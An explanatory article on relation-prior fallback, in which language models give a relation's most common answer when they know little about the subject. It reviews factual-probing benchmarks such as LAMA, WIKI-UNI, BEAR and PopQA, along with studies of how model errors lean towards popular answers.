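# Relation-prior fallback: how language models answer with a relation's most common value when they do not know the subject

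## What does it mean to fall back on a relation's most common answer?

A large language model can answer "physicist" when asked for Marie Curie's profession. When asked about somebody who barely appears in its training text, it usually still names a profession, which may simply be the most common one among people in general. Relation-prior fallback means giving an answer that is typical for the kind of question because the model has little usable knowledge of the person or thing being asked about.

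In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) recorded a case that looks like this fallback. They asked BERT-large, an early Google model that fills gaps in sentences, to fill in the profession of the politician Paul Toungui. Its five most probable answers were lawyer (with a probability of about one in three), journalist, teacher, doctor and physician. All of them are wrong, but they are all professions, so BERT-large had evidently learned what sort of word the sentence needed. A single answer can't show whether its ranking of the professions depended on Toungui at all.

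### Subject, relation and attribute

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject (Marie Curie), relation (profession) and attribute (physicist). In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) sort the possible answers to a question by whether they fit the subject, the relation or both. For the capital of Germany, "Rhine" and "BMW" fit the subject, "London" and "Canberra" fit the relation, and "Berlin" fits both. When a model falls back, it draws only on the answers that fit the relation.

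Two probabilities make this precise. The first, $p(a \mid s, r)$, is the probability of attribute $a$ given both the subject $s$ and the relation $r$. For a person with a single profession, full knowledge puts all of it on one answer. The other, $p(a \mid r)$, is the probability of the attribute given the relation alone, and this is the relation prior. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, define it as a sum over subjects:

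$$p(a \mid r) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid r)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(s, r)]$$

Here $a^*(s, r)$ is the true answer for subject $s$ and relation $r$, $p(s \mid r)$ is the share of questions about the relation that concern $s$, and the bracket equals 1 when $a$ is the true answer for $s$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is the share of questions about the relation whose true answer is $a$.

A model falls back when its output is close to $p(a \mid r)$ even though the question names a subject. Replacing one unfamiliar subject with another then barely changes its answer probabilities. In an example from Nichani and colleagues, such a model answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country.

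### Why the training loss rewards it

Training adjusts a language model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, averaged over the training data. Its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

Now suppose a predictor cannot use the subject at all. It has to output the same distribution, $q(a \mid r)$, for everybody. Its average loss is

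$$-\sum_a p(a \mid r) \ln q(a \mid r) = H + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $H = -\sum_a p(a \mid r) \ln p(a \mid r)$ is the entropy of the relation prior, a measure of how spread out the answers are, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ lies from $p$. The data fix $H$. The divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So the best that a subject-blind predictor can do is to output the relation prior itself, and its loss then equals the entropy of that prior.

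In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) use the term "no knowledge baseline" for the lowest loss a model can reach without using the person's name. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, with birthplaces drawn evenly from 800 cities and university majors from 100. The baseline is therefore $\ln 800$, or 6.68 nats, for birthplaces and $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, for majors. Any model that does better on the people in its training data must have learned something about individuals.

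This argument applies only to a predictor that *cannot* use the subject. A trained network can use subjects, and the training loss never scores it on names missing from the training data, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will return to the prior when it meets such a name. Only experiments on trained models can support the hypothesis that they fall back, and the results are mixed. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied image and text networks on eight datasets and found that predictions generally moved towards the best answer that ignores the input as the inputs grew less like the training data. They call that answer a "backup default output", though they also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that their biography models gave confident wrong answers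 about unseen people instead of matching the baseline.

### Four professions

This example uses invented numbers to show what falling back would look like to someone who sees only a model's answers. Suppose that each person in a test set has one of four professions, in the shares below, and that the model has learned these shares perfectly but knows nothing about any individual.

| Profession | Relation prior | Chance of sampling it and being right | Contribution to the loss (nats) |
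|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.367 |
| Footballer | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.347 |
| Writer | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.322 |
| Chemist | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.285 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.285 | 1.32 |

How often the model is right depends on how its user picks an answer from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely answer, "politician", and is right 40% of the time. Sampling picks an answer at random according to the probabilities and is right 28.5% of the time. The loss is 1.32 nats in both cases, because it depends on the probabilities and not on the answer picked. A model that put 0.97 on "politician" and 0.01 on each of the others would have the same greedy accuracy of 40% but a higher loss of 2.78 nats.

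The decoding method also changes which errors appear. If two in five of 1,000 people are politicians, greedy decoding still answers "politician" 1,000 times, so that answer accounts for every mistake. Under sampling, "politician" makes up only about a third of the wrong answers (0.24 out of 0.715), which is less than its share of the population, because it is so often correct. Judging whether a model's errors lean towards common values therefore requires knowing how its answers were chosen.

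A model with no knowledge of any subject can score well above zero, as with the 40% here, so a score above zero does not show that it knows any subject. Petroni and colleagues computed the corresponding figure for real facts. On their largest collection, which covers 41 relations, a baseline that always ranks a relation's most frequent answer first was right 22.0% of the time, against 32.3% for BERT-large. The baseline takes its answers from the test data, so no strategy that always gives the same answer for a relation can score higher. Its score also varies a great deal, and was only 4.6% on a separate set of birthplaces, so a fair comparison has to use the baseline for the relation being tested.

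### Common in what sense?

"The most common answer" can refer to at least four frequencies, and they come apart.

Answer frequency is how often an attribute is the correct answer among a relation's true facts. It depends on which subjects you count, because people with encyclopedia entries have a different mix of professions from the general population. It also differs from how famous an answer is. Paris is far more famous than Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein, but each is the capital of one country. If a model named Paris too often when it did not know a capital, answer frequency among countries could not explain the error.

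The loss argument concerns a different quantity, frequency in the training text, because $p(s \mid r)$ weights each subject by how often the text mentions it. In the example of the four professions, suppose the text states each footballer's profession twice as often as anyone else's. The shares become 0.40 for footballers, 0.32 for politicians, 0.16 for writers and 0.12 for chemists. A model that learned these shares perfectly would fall back on "footballer", although politicians still outnumber footballers.

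Even counting the text requires choosing what to count. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports separate document counts for subjects, for answers and for both together in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Across relations, the answer counts had a correlation of 0.57 with how well a simple linear map reproduced the model's answers, while the subject counts had a correlation of 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. The joint counts come from literal name matches anywhere in a document, so a page that mentions a person and a city counts even if the person only visited the city.

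Finally, the prompt-only distribution describes the answers a model gives when the question contains no subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, obtained it by masking the subject. They found that it can differ greatly from the true answers, by an amount that depends on the wording. It is the most direct estimate of a model's own relation prior, but each estimate applies to only one wording.

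### Other ways to answer without the fact

A model that doesn't know a subject can still guess from the subject's name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may give South Korea as the citizenship of "Kye Ji-Su" because of how the name looks. This name-cue guess depends on the subject's name, and a different name would have produced a different country. In another of their examples, a model gives "London" as the birthplace of "Adam Doe" because of the words "was born in", whoever the subject is. That is much closer to pure fallback. Both kinds of guess can be correct. A model that places Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden may have stored the fact, or may only be guessing from a Swedish-sounding name.

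Other errors come from knowing something about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the example of a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, and the model uses that association for the wrong relation. They contrast this with "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has nothing stored. To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

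By that rule, 7,381 of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors, or 84%, were unassociated. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, unassociated errors made up 94% of all answers and associated errors 1%. Among those with the most views, the shares were 34% and 14%. This fits the idea that models rely less on the subject when it is obscure, but it is weaker evidence for fallback than it looks. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it too, and an "unassociated" error may still depend partly on the subject. An answer can also be independent of the subject without being typical of the relation, as with Portland, which is hardly the most common birthplace in America.

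Models sometimes make up an answer about an unfamiliar subject instead of giving a common one. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about fictitious subjects. One answer gave "United States" as the location of Tedoso Hall, as fallback would predict. Another gave "Golan Vekstein" as the chief executive of a company. That name is not a common answer for the relation, and the model composed it as a name of roughly the right kind.

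### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts help explain where a typical answer comes from. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer of the network updates these vectors and passes them to the next layer. Zucchet and colleagues trained models with eight layers, but large models have many more.

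Each layer contains two kinds of sublayer. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the tokens it can see and copies a weighted mixture of information from them. At the end of a question, for example, a head might read mostly from the person's name or mostly from the word "profession". The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) summarises the standard account, in which the network looks up facts about the subject in the MLPs, and attention carries the subject's information to where the network needs it.

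Every head and every MLP *adds* its output to the vector that is already there. At the last token, a final linear map turns the accumulated vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Because the final map is linear, apart from a rescaling step, the logit of any answer is a sum:

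$$\text{logit}(a) = \text{starting vector's part} + \sum_{\text{heads}} c_h(a) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} c_m(a)$$

Chughtai and colleagues use this property to work out how much each head contributes to each answer and which words in the question that contribution comes from.

The sum also suggests how fallback could arise inside a network. Suppose some parts of the network respond only to the relation, and their contributions alone would give the four invented shares above. Suppose also that the subject is a chemist, and that the parts responding to the subject add 3 to the logit of "chemist". The probability of "chemist" then rises from 0.15 to 0.78, and the model answers correctly. If those parts add nothing, the model's probabilities are just the relation prior. If they add 0.5, "chemist" rises to 0.23 but "politician" stays ahead at 0.36, so greedy decoding still returns "politician" even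 though the network has some information about this person.

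## Did early tests of model knowledge measure facts or common answers?

The question about Paul Toungui's profession comes from LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a test that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. LAMA turns facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counts a fact as known if the model's most probable word for the gap is correct. Its largest part, which most later studies used, holds 34,039 facts from the public database Wikidata. They cover 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts and one hand-written template for each. Every answer is a single token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of about 21,000.

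BERT-large's 32.3% on this collection looked impressive at the time because a conventional program that extracts facts from text scored only 33.8%, even though it was given sentences that stated the answers. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models "might become a viable alternative" to databases extracted from text. Within two years, other researchers argued that much of the score came from guessing.

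LAMA's results contain evidence for both factual knowledge and common answers. For "capital" and its inverse, "capital of", hardly any two subjects share an answer. BERT-large got 74.5% of these right, while the most-common-answer baseline got 1.8%, so fallback can't explain that result. For relations in which a subject can have several answers, such as "shares a border with", BERT-large scored 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%.

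Petroni and colleagues also compared accuracy with word counts in a reconstruction of BERT's training text. Accuracy rose with mentions of the attribute (which these papers call the object), but not with mentions of the subject. A model that favours answers that were common in its training text and makes little use of the subject would produce this pattern. A model that recalls facts might also produce it, because text that often mentions Paris probably also states more of the facts whose answer is Paris.

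### Guesses from names

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT-base for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. These answers look like guesses based on the names rather than relation-prior fallback. Zhong, Friedman and Chen point out in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) that French is the right answer to 60% of LAMA's native-language questions. A model that always gave the test's most common answer would therefore have got all five right.

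To find out how much names contributed, Poerner and colleagues first removed every LAMA question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". This cut 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Next they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggests, and deleted the question if the true answer was among its top three guesses. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

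BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. The remaining questions do not seem to have been harder in general, because when Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector learned for that Wikipedia entry, BERT-base's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. But the filter deletes the question about Jean Marais even though a model may well have stored the fact that he spoke French, so the drop shows only how much of the score names could explain.

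The filter also left LAMA's common answers in place. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 23.8% on LAMA-UHN, compared with 21.8% for BERT-base with the hand-written templates.

Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, reached the harsher conclusion that BERT's knowledge was mainly guesswork. Adding a Wikipedia search to BERT-base raised its LAMA score by about ten percentage points, even though BERT had already seen Wikipedia in training. But this result concerns the facts that BERT failed to recall, and does not show how it got the others right.

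### The same favourites on a balanced test

The answers to some of LAMA's relations are very lopsided. For example, Antarctica is the answer to 72% of its questions about continents. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) traces this to random sampling from Wikidata, which included many small islands off the Antarctic coast.

Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, that has no such favourites. They kept LAMA's 41 relations and sampled 50,000 Wikidata facts for each. Within each relation, they counted how many facts shared each answer and took the median of these counts. They dropped answers with fewer facts than the median and removed facts from the others until they matched it, so that every remaining answer is correct equally often. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts.

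BERT-large's predictions should also have spread out if they followed the facts. These averages over relations for the hand-written templates show that they hardly did.

| Share of questions (%) | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the most common true answer | 22.04 | 1.68 |
| Covered by the five most common true answers | 48.03 | 7.78 |
| Covered by the model's most frequent prediction | 31.09 | 27.12 |
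| Covered by its five most frequent predictions | 57.93 | 52.18 |
| Answered correctly | 30.36 | 16.47 |

The model's predictions on the two tests had a correlation above 0.8 in more than half of the relations. This held for hand-written prompts and for two kinds of automatically chosen ones. RoBERTa-large, a similar model from Facebook, behaved the same way, and its accuracy fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

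The table also shows that BERT-large gave one of its five most frequent answers to 52.18% of the WIKI-UNI questions. Any five answers can be correct for at most 7.78% of these questions, so BERT-large gave one of its frequent answers wrongly to at least 44.4% of them. These mistakes make up more than half of all its errors.

The same table also contains evidence against complete fallback, which Cao and colleagues emphasize less. Always giving the same answer scores at most 1.68% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT-large scored almost ten times that. On LAMA, BERT-large scored only 1.4 times as much as the best constant answer. Its score was lower on WIKI-UNI, the balanced test, but that result is better evidence that its answers depended on the subject. The model could have used the subject's name without recalling the fact, because WIKI-UNI does not filter out subjects whose names hint at the answer.

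The fall from 30.36% to 16.47% reflects more than the loss of credit for common answers. LAMA's facts come from a collection that matches Wikidata entries to Wikipedia sentences, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues took their facts directly from Wikidata, so some may not have appeared in BERT's training data.

### Hiding the subject

Cao and colleagues then compared the prompt-only distribution, from inputs such as "___ was born in ___", with the model's predictions for the full questions in WIKI-UNI. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, again for all three kinds of prompts. They describe the model's behaviour as "guided guessing", in which it draws on the answers that the prompt alone makes likely and the subject has a moderate influence. In most relations with a low correlation, the subject helped to show what type of answer the sentence needed.

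This comparison is between whole distributions, so it can't show that any single answer ignored its subject. Suppose a model answers "London" for 60 people out of 100 and "Paris" for 40, and that hiding the names gives the same split. The distributions match perfectly whether the model assigns the two cities at random or gives "London" for every Londoner and "Paris" for every Parisian. BERT-large's low accuracy on WIKI-UNI rules out anything close to the second case, but the model could still be guessing from cues in the names. If a model gives "Rome" for every Italian-sounding name, for example, "Rome" becomes one of its most common answers because of the subjects.

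A sentence with two blanks is also unusual input for BERT, which was trained to fill gaps in mostly intact text. Here, one blank replaces a name that averages 3.7 tokens. BERT's answer may therefore reflect how it handles an odd sentence as much as its relation prior. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of masking in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* and concede that it may not be the best way to estimate a prompt's bias.

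### Prompts that fit the test

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups raised LAMA scores by finding better prompts. Cao and colleagues argued that these prompts mostly fitted the test's common answers. Hand-written prompts scored 30.36%, prompts mined from text 39.49%, and prompts found by automatic search 40.36%. With the subject removed, the higher-scoring prompts also produced predictions closer to the distribution of LAMA's true answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 12.27 for hand-written prompts, 10.40 for mined prompts, and 10.27 for automatically found prompts.

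The most striking example is citizenship. The hand-written prompt "x is y citizen" scored 0%, while "x returned to y" scored 43.58%, although returning to a country is weak evidence of citizenship. The divergence fell from 24.67 with the first prompt to 6.32 with the second. For the relation "work location", the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, compared with 11.01% for "x used to work in y".

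The citizenship case is less clear than it looks because the hand-written prompt is ungrammatical. The gap in "x is y citizen" needs an adjective, but LAMA accepts only the name of a country. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, BERT-base filled it with "Danish" for Jens Evensen, a Norwegian. The new prompt fixed the grammar, which alone would lower the divergence.

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues supports this reading. They put ten example facts before each question, which raised BERT-large's accuracy on citizenship by 43 points and the share of its answers that were countries by 84 points. Over all relations, accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. But among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up in 33% of cases and down in 31%, which is close to chance. The examples helped the model give the right type of answer but did very little to help it pick the correct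 one within that type. Without the examples, only 68% of BERT-large's answers were of the right type. The rest could not have come from the relation prior, which gives no probability to words of the wrong type. Some of the model's most frequent answers on WIKI-UNI may also have been words of the wrong type.

Cao and colleagues also added a paragraph found by a search program to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 34.83% to 64.13% when the paragraph contained the answer, and fell from 25.37% to 23.26% when it did not. So when the paragraph included the right answer, the model often gave it instead of an answer that the original prompt favoured.

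The case against *tuned* prompts is stronger. Researchers tune a prompt by adjusting its words, or the vectors that stand for them, until the model answers well on a set of practice facts. Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts for a network that had BERT's design but random weights, and so no knowledge. Their method, OptiPrompt, still found prompts that led the network to answer some LAMA questions correctly, mostly by producing each relation's most common answer. With the real BERT, an earlier method called AutoPrompt found the prompt "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" for the relation "position held", and BERT then answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

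Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy and hard facts, counting a fact as easy if at least one of three control models, fitted to the practice facts, could predict it.

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Nearly all of AutoPrompt's advantage over the hand-written prompts comes from the easy facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts as well, so tuning did more than fit common answers. Even correct answers on the hard facts don't prove recall, since BERT may connect names with places in ways that the control models missed. Zhong and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show which strategy produced a particular answer.

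Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, came closer to testing individual answers. For each question, they recorded the correct answer's rank in the model's predictions with the subject shown and with it masked, then computed the correlation between the two ranks.

| Prompts | All questions | Wrongly answered questions |
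|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.260 | 0.258 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.380 | 0.416 |
| P-tuning | 0.432 | 0.479 |

With tuned prompts, the correct answer's rank depends more on how the model ranks answers when no subject is given, and this dependence is slightly stronger among the questions the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias causes some of the errors. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.416 accounts for about 17% of the variation in rank. Leaving out the questions the model got right also removes every case in which the correct answer ranked first, which can change the correlation by itself. The ranks are also those of the correct answer, so they don't show that the wrong answer was a common one.

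Part of the bias comes from the facts used to train the prompts. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of training facts for each relation's two most common answers to match the number for the third. P-tuning's answers to prompts with the subject masked became more evenly distributed, and its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.8%.

### How much of the score was fallback?

The 22% baseline overstates what BERT could have scored through fallback, because BERT had no access to the test's answers. Xu and colleagues calculated a more relevant baseline from BERT-base's own predictions. For each prompt, they masked the subject, took the model's top answer of the right type, and gave that answer to every question.

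| Prompts | Always the prompt's favourite (LAMA) | Normal answers (LAMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 5.23% | 37.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.52% | 43.9% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47% | 49.4% |

With hand-written prompts, no more than about 5 of the 37 points can come from the model giving the prompt's most likely answer and happening to be right. That is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' claim that earlier scores came mainly from biased prompts. A bias can also help in a weaker way, by deciding between two answers that both fit the subject's name, but the table doesn't measure this. When Xu and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the bias from the model's internal vectors, accuracy fell on LAMA and rose on WIKI-UNI. LAMA scores seem to have reflected a mix of recalled facts, guesses from the subject's name and common answers, with common answers mattering most where researchers had tuned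 the prompts.

Later work removed some of the doubts about this evidence. Saynova and colleagues tested single answers and avoided the strange double blank by replacing the subject with an ordinary word, as in "He was born in". They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a text-generating model from OpenAI, completes correctly and that other researchers had treated as examples of recall. In 335 cases, the same answer was among the model's ten most probable words without the subject. Another 155 answers matched a guess from the person's name, and 20 more met both conditions. The remaining 699, or 58%, showed no sign of either shortcut.

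Being in the top ten doesn't prove that the model guessed, so Saynova and colleagues also added random noise to the subject's vectors. Answers that the model could also give without the subject tended to lose less probability (a correlation of −0.41). This suggests that some correct answers depend little on the subject, which the comparison of distributions could not establish. A few prompts gave the answer away, such as one that ends "professionally plays the sport of ice". The 1,209 facts include only correct answers, so the test does not cover errors.

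It was also unclear whether larger models would behave the same way, since BERT-large has only about 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cao and colleagues left text-generating models for later work. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta with about twenty times as many parameters, and found that it too did far better on LAMA (51.9%) than on WIKI-UNI (27.5%).

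Wiland and colleagues compared 22 models on a new test, BEAR, in which a model chooses the most probable of several complete sentences. Within each relation, every possible answer is correct equally often, so always choosing the same one does no better than chance, which is 4.7% overall. BERT-large scored 19.9%, GPT-2 XL 26.2% and Llama 2 13B 66.9%. The larger models' accuracy also depended less on wording. Changing "The capital of x is y" to a sentence about the seat of government cut BERT-base's accuracy by about 80% but did not affect that of the Llama 2 models.

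A model that always gave the relation's most common answer could not score 66.9% on a balanced test, so by 2023 the better models were using the subject. Some of their correct answers may still have been guesses from names, because BEAR excludes subjects whose names resemble the answer but keeps people with Italian-sounding names. It also excludes subjects and answers whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views over about seven years, and a model would be most likely to fall back when asked about such obscure subjects.

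## Do recent models' wrong answers lean towards common or popular ones?

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a test that includes many of the obscure subjects that BEAR leaves out. The researchers made about 14,000 questions by putting Wikidata facts into templates such as "What is ___'s occupation?", with one template for each of 16 relations. They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, and sampled popular subjects more heavily because the test would otherwise have contained few of them.

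GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading family of models, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, its davinci-003 version scored 19%, while GPT-Neo 6B, a far smaller open model, scored 15%. Larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month. Newer models score much higher. In *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 69.6% of 499 PopQA questions correctly, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered 63.5%.

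Low accuracy on obscure subjects doesn't show which wrong answers a model gives. Suppose that 19 of 100 obscure people are politicians. A model that answers "politician" every time scores 19%. A model also scores 19% if it gives the right profession for 19 people and a different wrong one for each of the other 81. On PopQA, a model that answered 19 correctly and declined to answer the rest would score 19% too, because the scoring checks only whether the reply contains an accepted answer.

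Mallen and colleagues write that models often gave the dominant answer for relations with few possible answers, such as "red" for colours, but they don't publish counts. They also saw signs that models guessed from cues in the subject's name. Accuracy on questions about which country a place is in was high and did not rise with popularity. In another test, EntityQuestions, many obscure subjects have the answer in their names, such as "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", whose capital is Marseille.

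The few errors that Mallen and colleagues print don't look like fallback. Davinci-003 placed Pierre, the city in South Dakota, in France, presumably because the name is French. It also named Sachin Kundalkar, an Indian film-maker, as the director of the Serbian film *The White Suit*, and he is not a typical answer to a question about who directed a film. But Mallen and colleagues picked these cases to show how a Wikipedia search can help, so they are poor evidence about errors in general.

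### Repeated answers and changing ones

Chauhan sampled five answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to work out which detection methods would catch which errors. Chauhan then scored each question on consistency (how far the answers agree) and confidence (from the model's token probabilities). A cut-off on each score, placed where it best separates right answers from wrong ones, sorts the questions into four cells. These are the percentages for the 115 questions whose subjects had at most 100 page views a month.

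| Cell | Answers | Confidence | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Change | High | 8.7 | 20.0 | 11.3 |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | 13.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Confabulation | Change | Low | 50.4 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | 27.8 | 12.2 | 19.1 |

For all three models, the largest category is changing answers with low confidence. Chauhan links fallback to the repeated answers instead, and suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes settle on the most common answer for the template, such as "politician", and repeat it confidently, while Llama does the same with less confidence. This is plausible, but Chauhan does not report how often each answer occurred, so we don't know how many were "politician" or another typical answer.

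The percentages cover correct answers as well as wrong ones. The cut-offs tend to put correct answers in the Entrenched cell, and GPT-4o answered most of the 499 questions correctly, so it probably knew some of the 34 obscure subjects in its Entrenched cell. A high consistency score also doesn't guarantee identical answers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score compares vectors that represent whole replies, so two replies that are identical except that one says "politician" and the other "lawyer" could be similar enough to count as agreement.

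A model may be falling back even if its answers change between samples. In the earlier example of the four professions, a model that falls back perfectly answers "politician" in 40% of samples, and the chance that five samples all name the same profession is about 1.2%. Chauhan's method would probably put this model in the Confabulation cell, together with a model that invents a new name each time. Fallback produces repeated answers only if one answer dominates the relation, or if the model puts much more probability on its most likely answer than that answer's actual frequency justifies.

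### Counts of the answers themselves

A more direct test is to count a model's wrong answers for each relation and compare them with the answers it gives when the subject is missing. Cao and colleagues came close to this for BERT in 2021. *LM-PUB-QUIZ* (2024) gives a small example with a later model, for a single relation, the continent a place belongs to. It uses BEAR's balanced questions to measure how models divide their probability among the continents. Because the questions are balanced, a model that knew all the answers would favour no continent.

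RoBERTa-base, from 2019, was right 45% of the time and leaned towards South America and Antarctica. Mistral-7B, from 2023, was right 98% of the time and divided its probability almost evenly. A model that makes so few errors can't lean far towards any one answer, so this even split doesn't show how it answers when it doesn't know. Antarctica is a common answer in Wikidata, but English text presumably mentions Europe far more often than South America, so a model can favour an answer that isn't the most common one.

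### Famous wrong options

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested for a different lean, towards answers that are famous overall. They took 12,210 questions from four existing tests and used GPT-4o to generate 20 wrong answers to each. They scored the popularity of every *answer* by its Wikipedia page views, then built six multiple-choice versions of each question, all with four options. The table gives averages over 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The last column is the correlation between whether the model was correct and the popularity of the option it chose.

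| Options | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong options drawn at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| Three most popular wrong options, all more popular than the correct one | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Wrong options of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the correct one | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| One very popular wrong option and two moderately popular ones | 40.1% | −0.57 |
| Wrong options all less popular than the correct one | 43.3% | +0.19 |
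| "None of the above" is correct | 14.5% | −0.48 |

Most of the −0.88 correlation that Abdallah and colleagues present as evidence of a strong bias follows from the study's design. When every wrong option is more popular than the correct one, any mistake means choosing a more popular option. If, across all questions, every correct option had a lower popularity score than every wrong option, any model with 43.8% accuracy would have a correlation of about −0.86, leaving ties aside, whatever the reason for its mistakes. A model that chose at random would have a correlation of −0.75.

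Accuracy is a better guide, and it barely changed. It rose by 1.3 points when the three most popular wrong options replaced random ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous option can be easy to rule out because it has little to do with the question. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the wrong options were one very popular option and two moderately popular ones.

The way mistakes divide among the wrong options is better evidence of a preference for popular answers. When the wrong options were the three most popular ones, about 95% of the mistakes fell on the top two, compared with 67% under an even split. The preference looks much weaker when "None of the above" is correct and one very famous option competes with two obscure ones. In Abdallah and colleagues' published breakdown for this version, models chose the famous option 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the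 time, leaving 55% for the two obscure options, or 27.5% each on average.

Popular wrong options also seem to have hurt some stronger models from 2024 and 2025. On 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7% with the most popular ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. Unlike the correlation, these drops don't follow from the design. Part of them could still come from plausibility, since GPT-4o rated the more popular wrong options as slightly more plausible (a correlation of about 0.2).

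Abdallah and colleagues tested whether these mistakes are due to ignorance or whether famous options draw models away from answers they know. They first asked five open models the questions without any options. They then kept the questions that each model had answered correctly and added the three most popular wrong options. The models now chose the right answer only 52.0% of the time, and 99.8% of their wrong choices were more popular than the right answer. The 99.8% again follows from the design. The 52.0% is surprisingly low, but there is no matching figure for the same questions with random wrong options, so it can't show how much of the loss was due to popularity.

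They also found that 29% of the mistakes with popular wrong options disappeared when the wrong options were less popular than the correct one. But average accuracy was almost the same in the two versions (43.8% and 43.3%), so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong. The 29% figure is therefore weak evidence that popularity caused those mistakes.

Prompts that discouraged relying on popularity made little difference. On one of the four sets of questions, the one whose wrong options were most popular, a warning that popular options may be incorrect raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 48.3% but lowered that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 42.0% to 37.8%. A prompt to think step by step raised Llama's accuracy to 49.3% but lowered that of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 52.6% to 48.3%. The scores came from the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the prompt, so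 the models apparently could not write out any reasoning before answering. Ten worked examples raised Llama's accuracy by two points, but Llama also chose from the more popular half of the options more often, 54.8% of the time instead of 51.7%.

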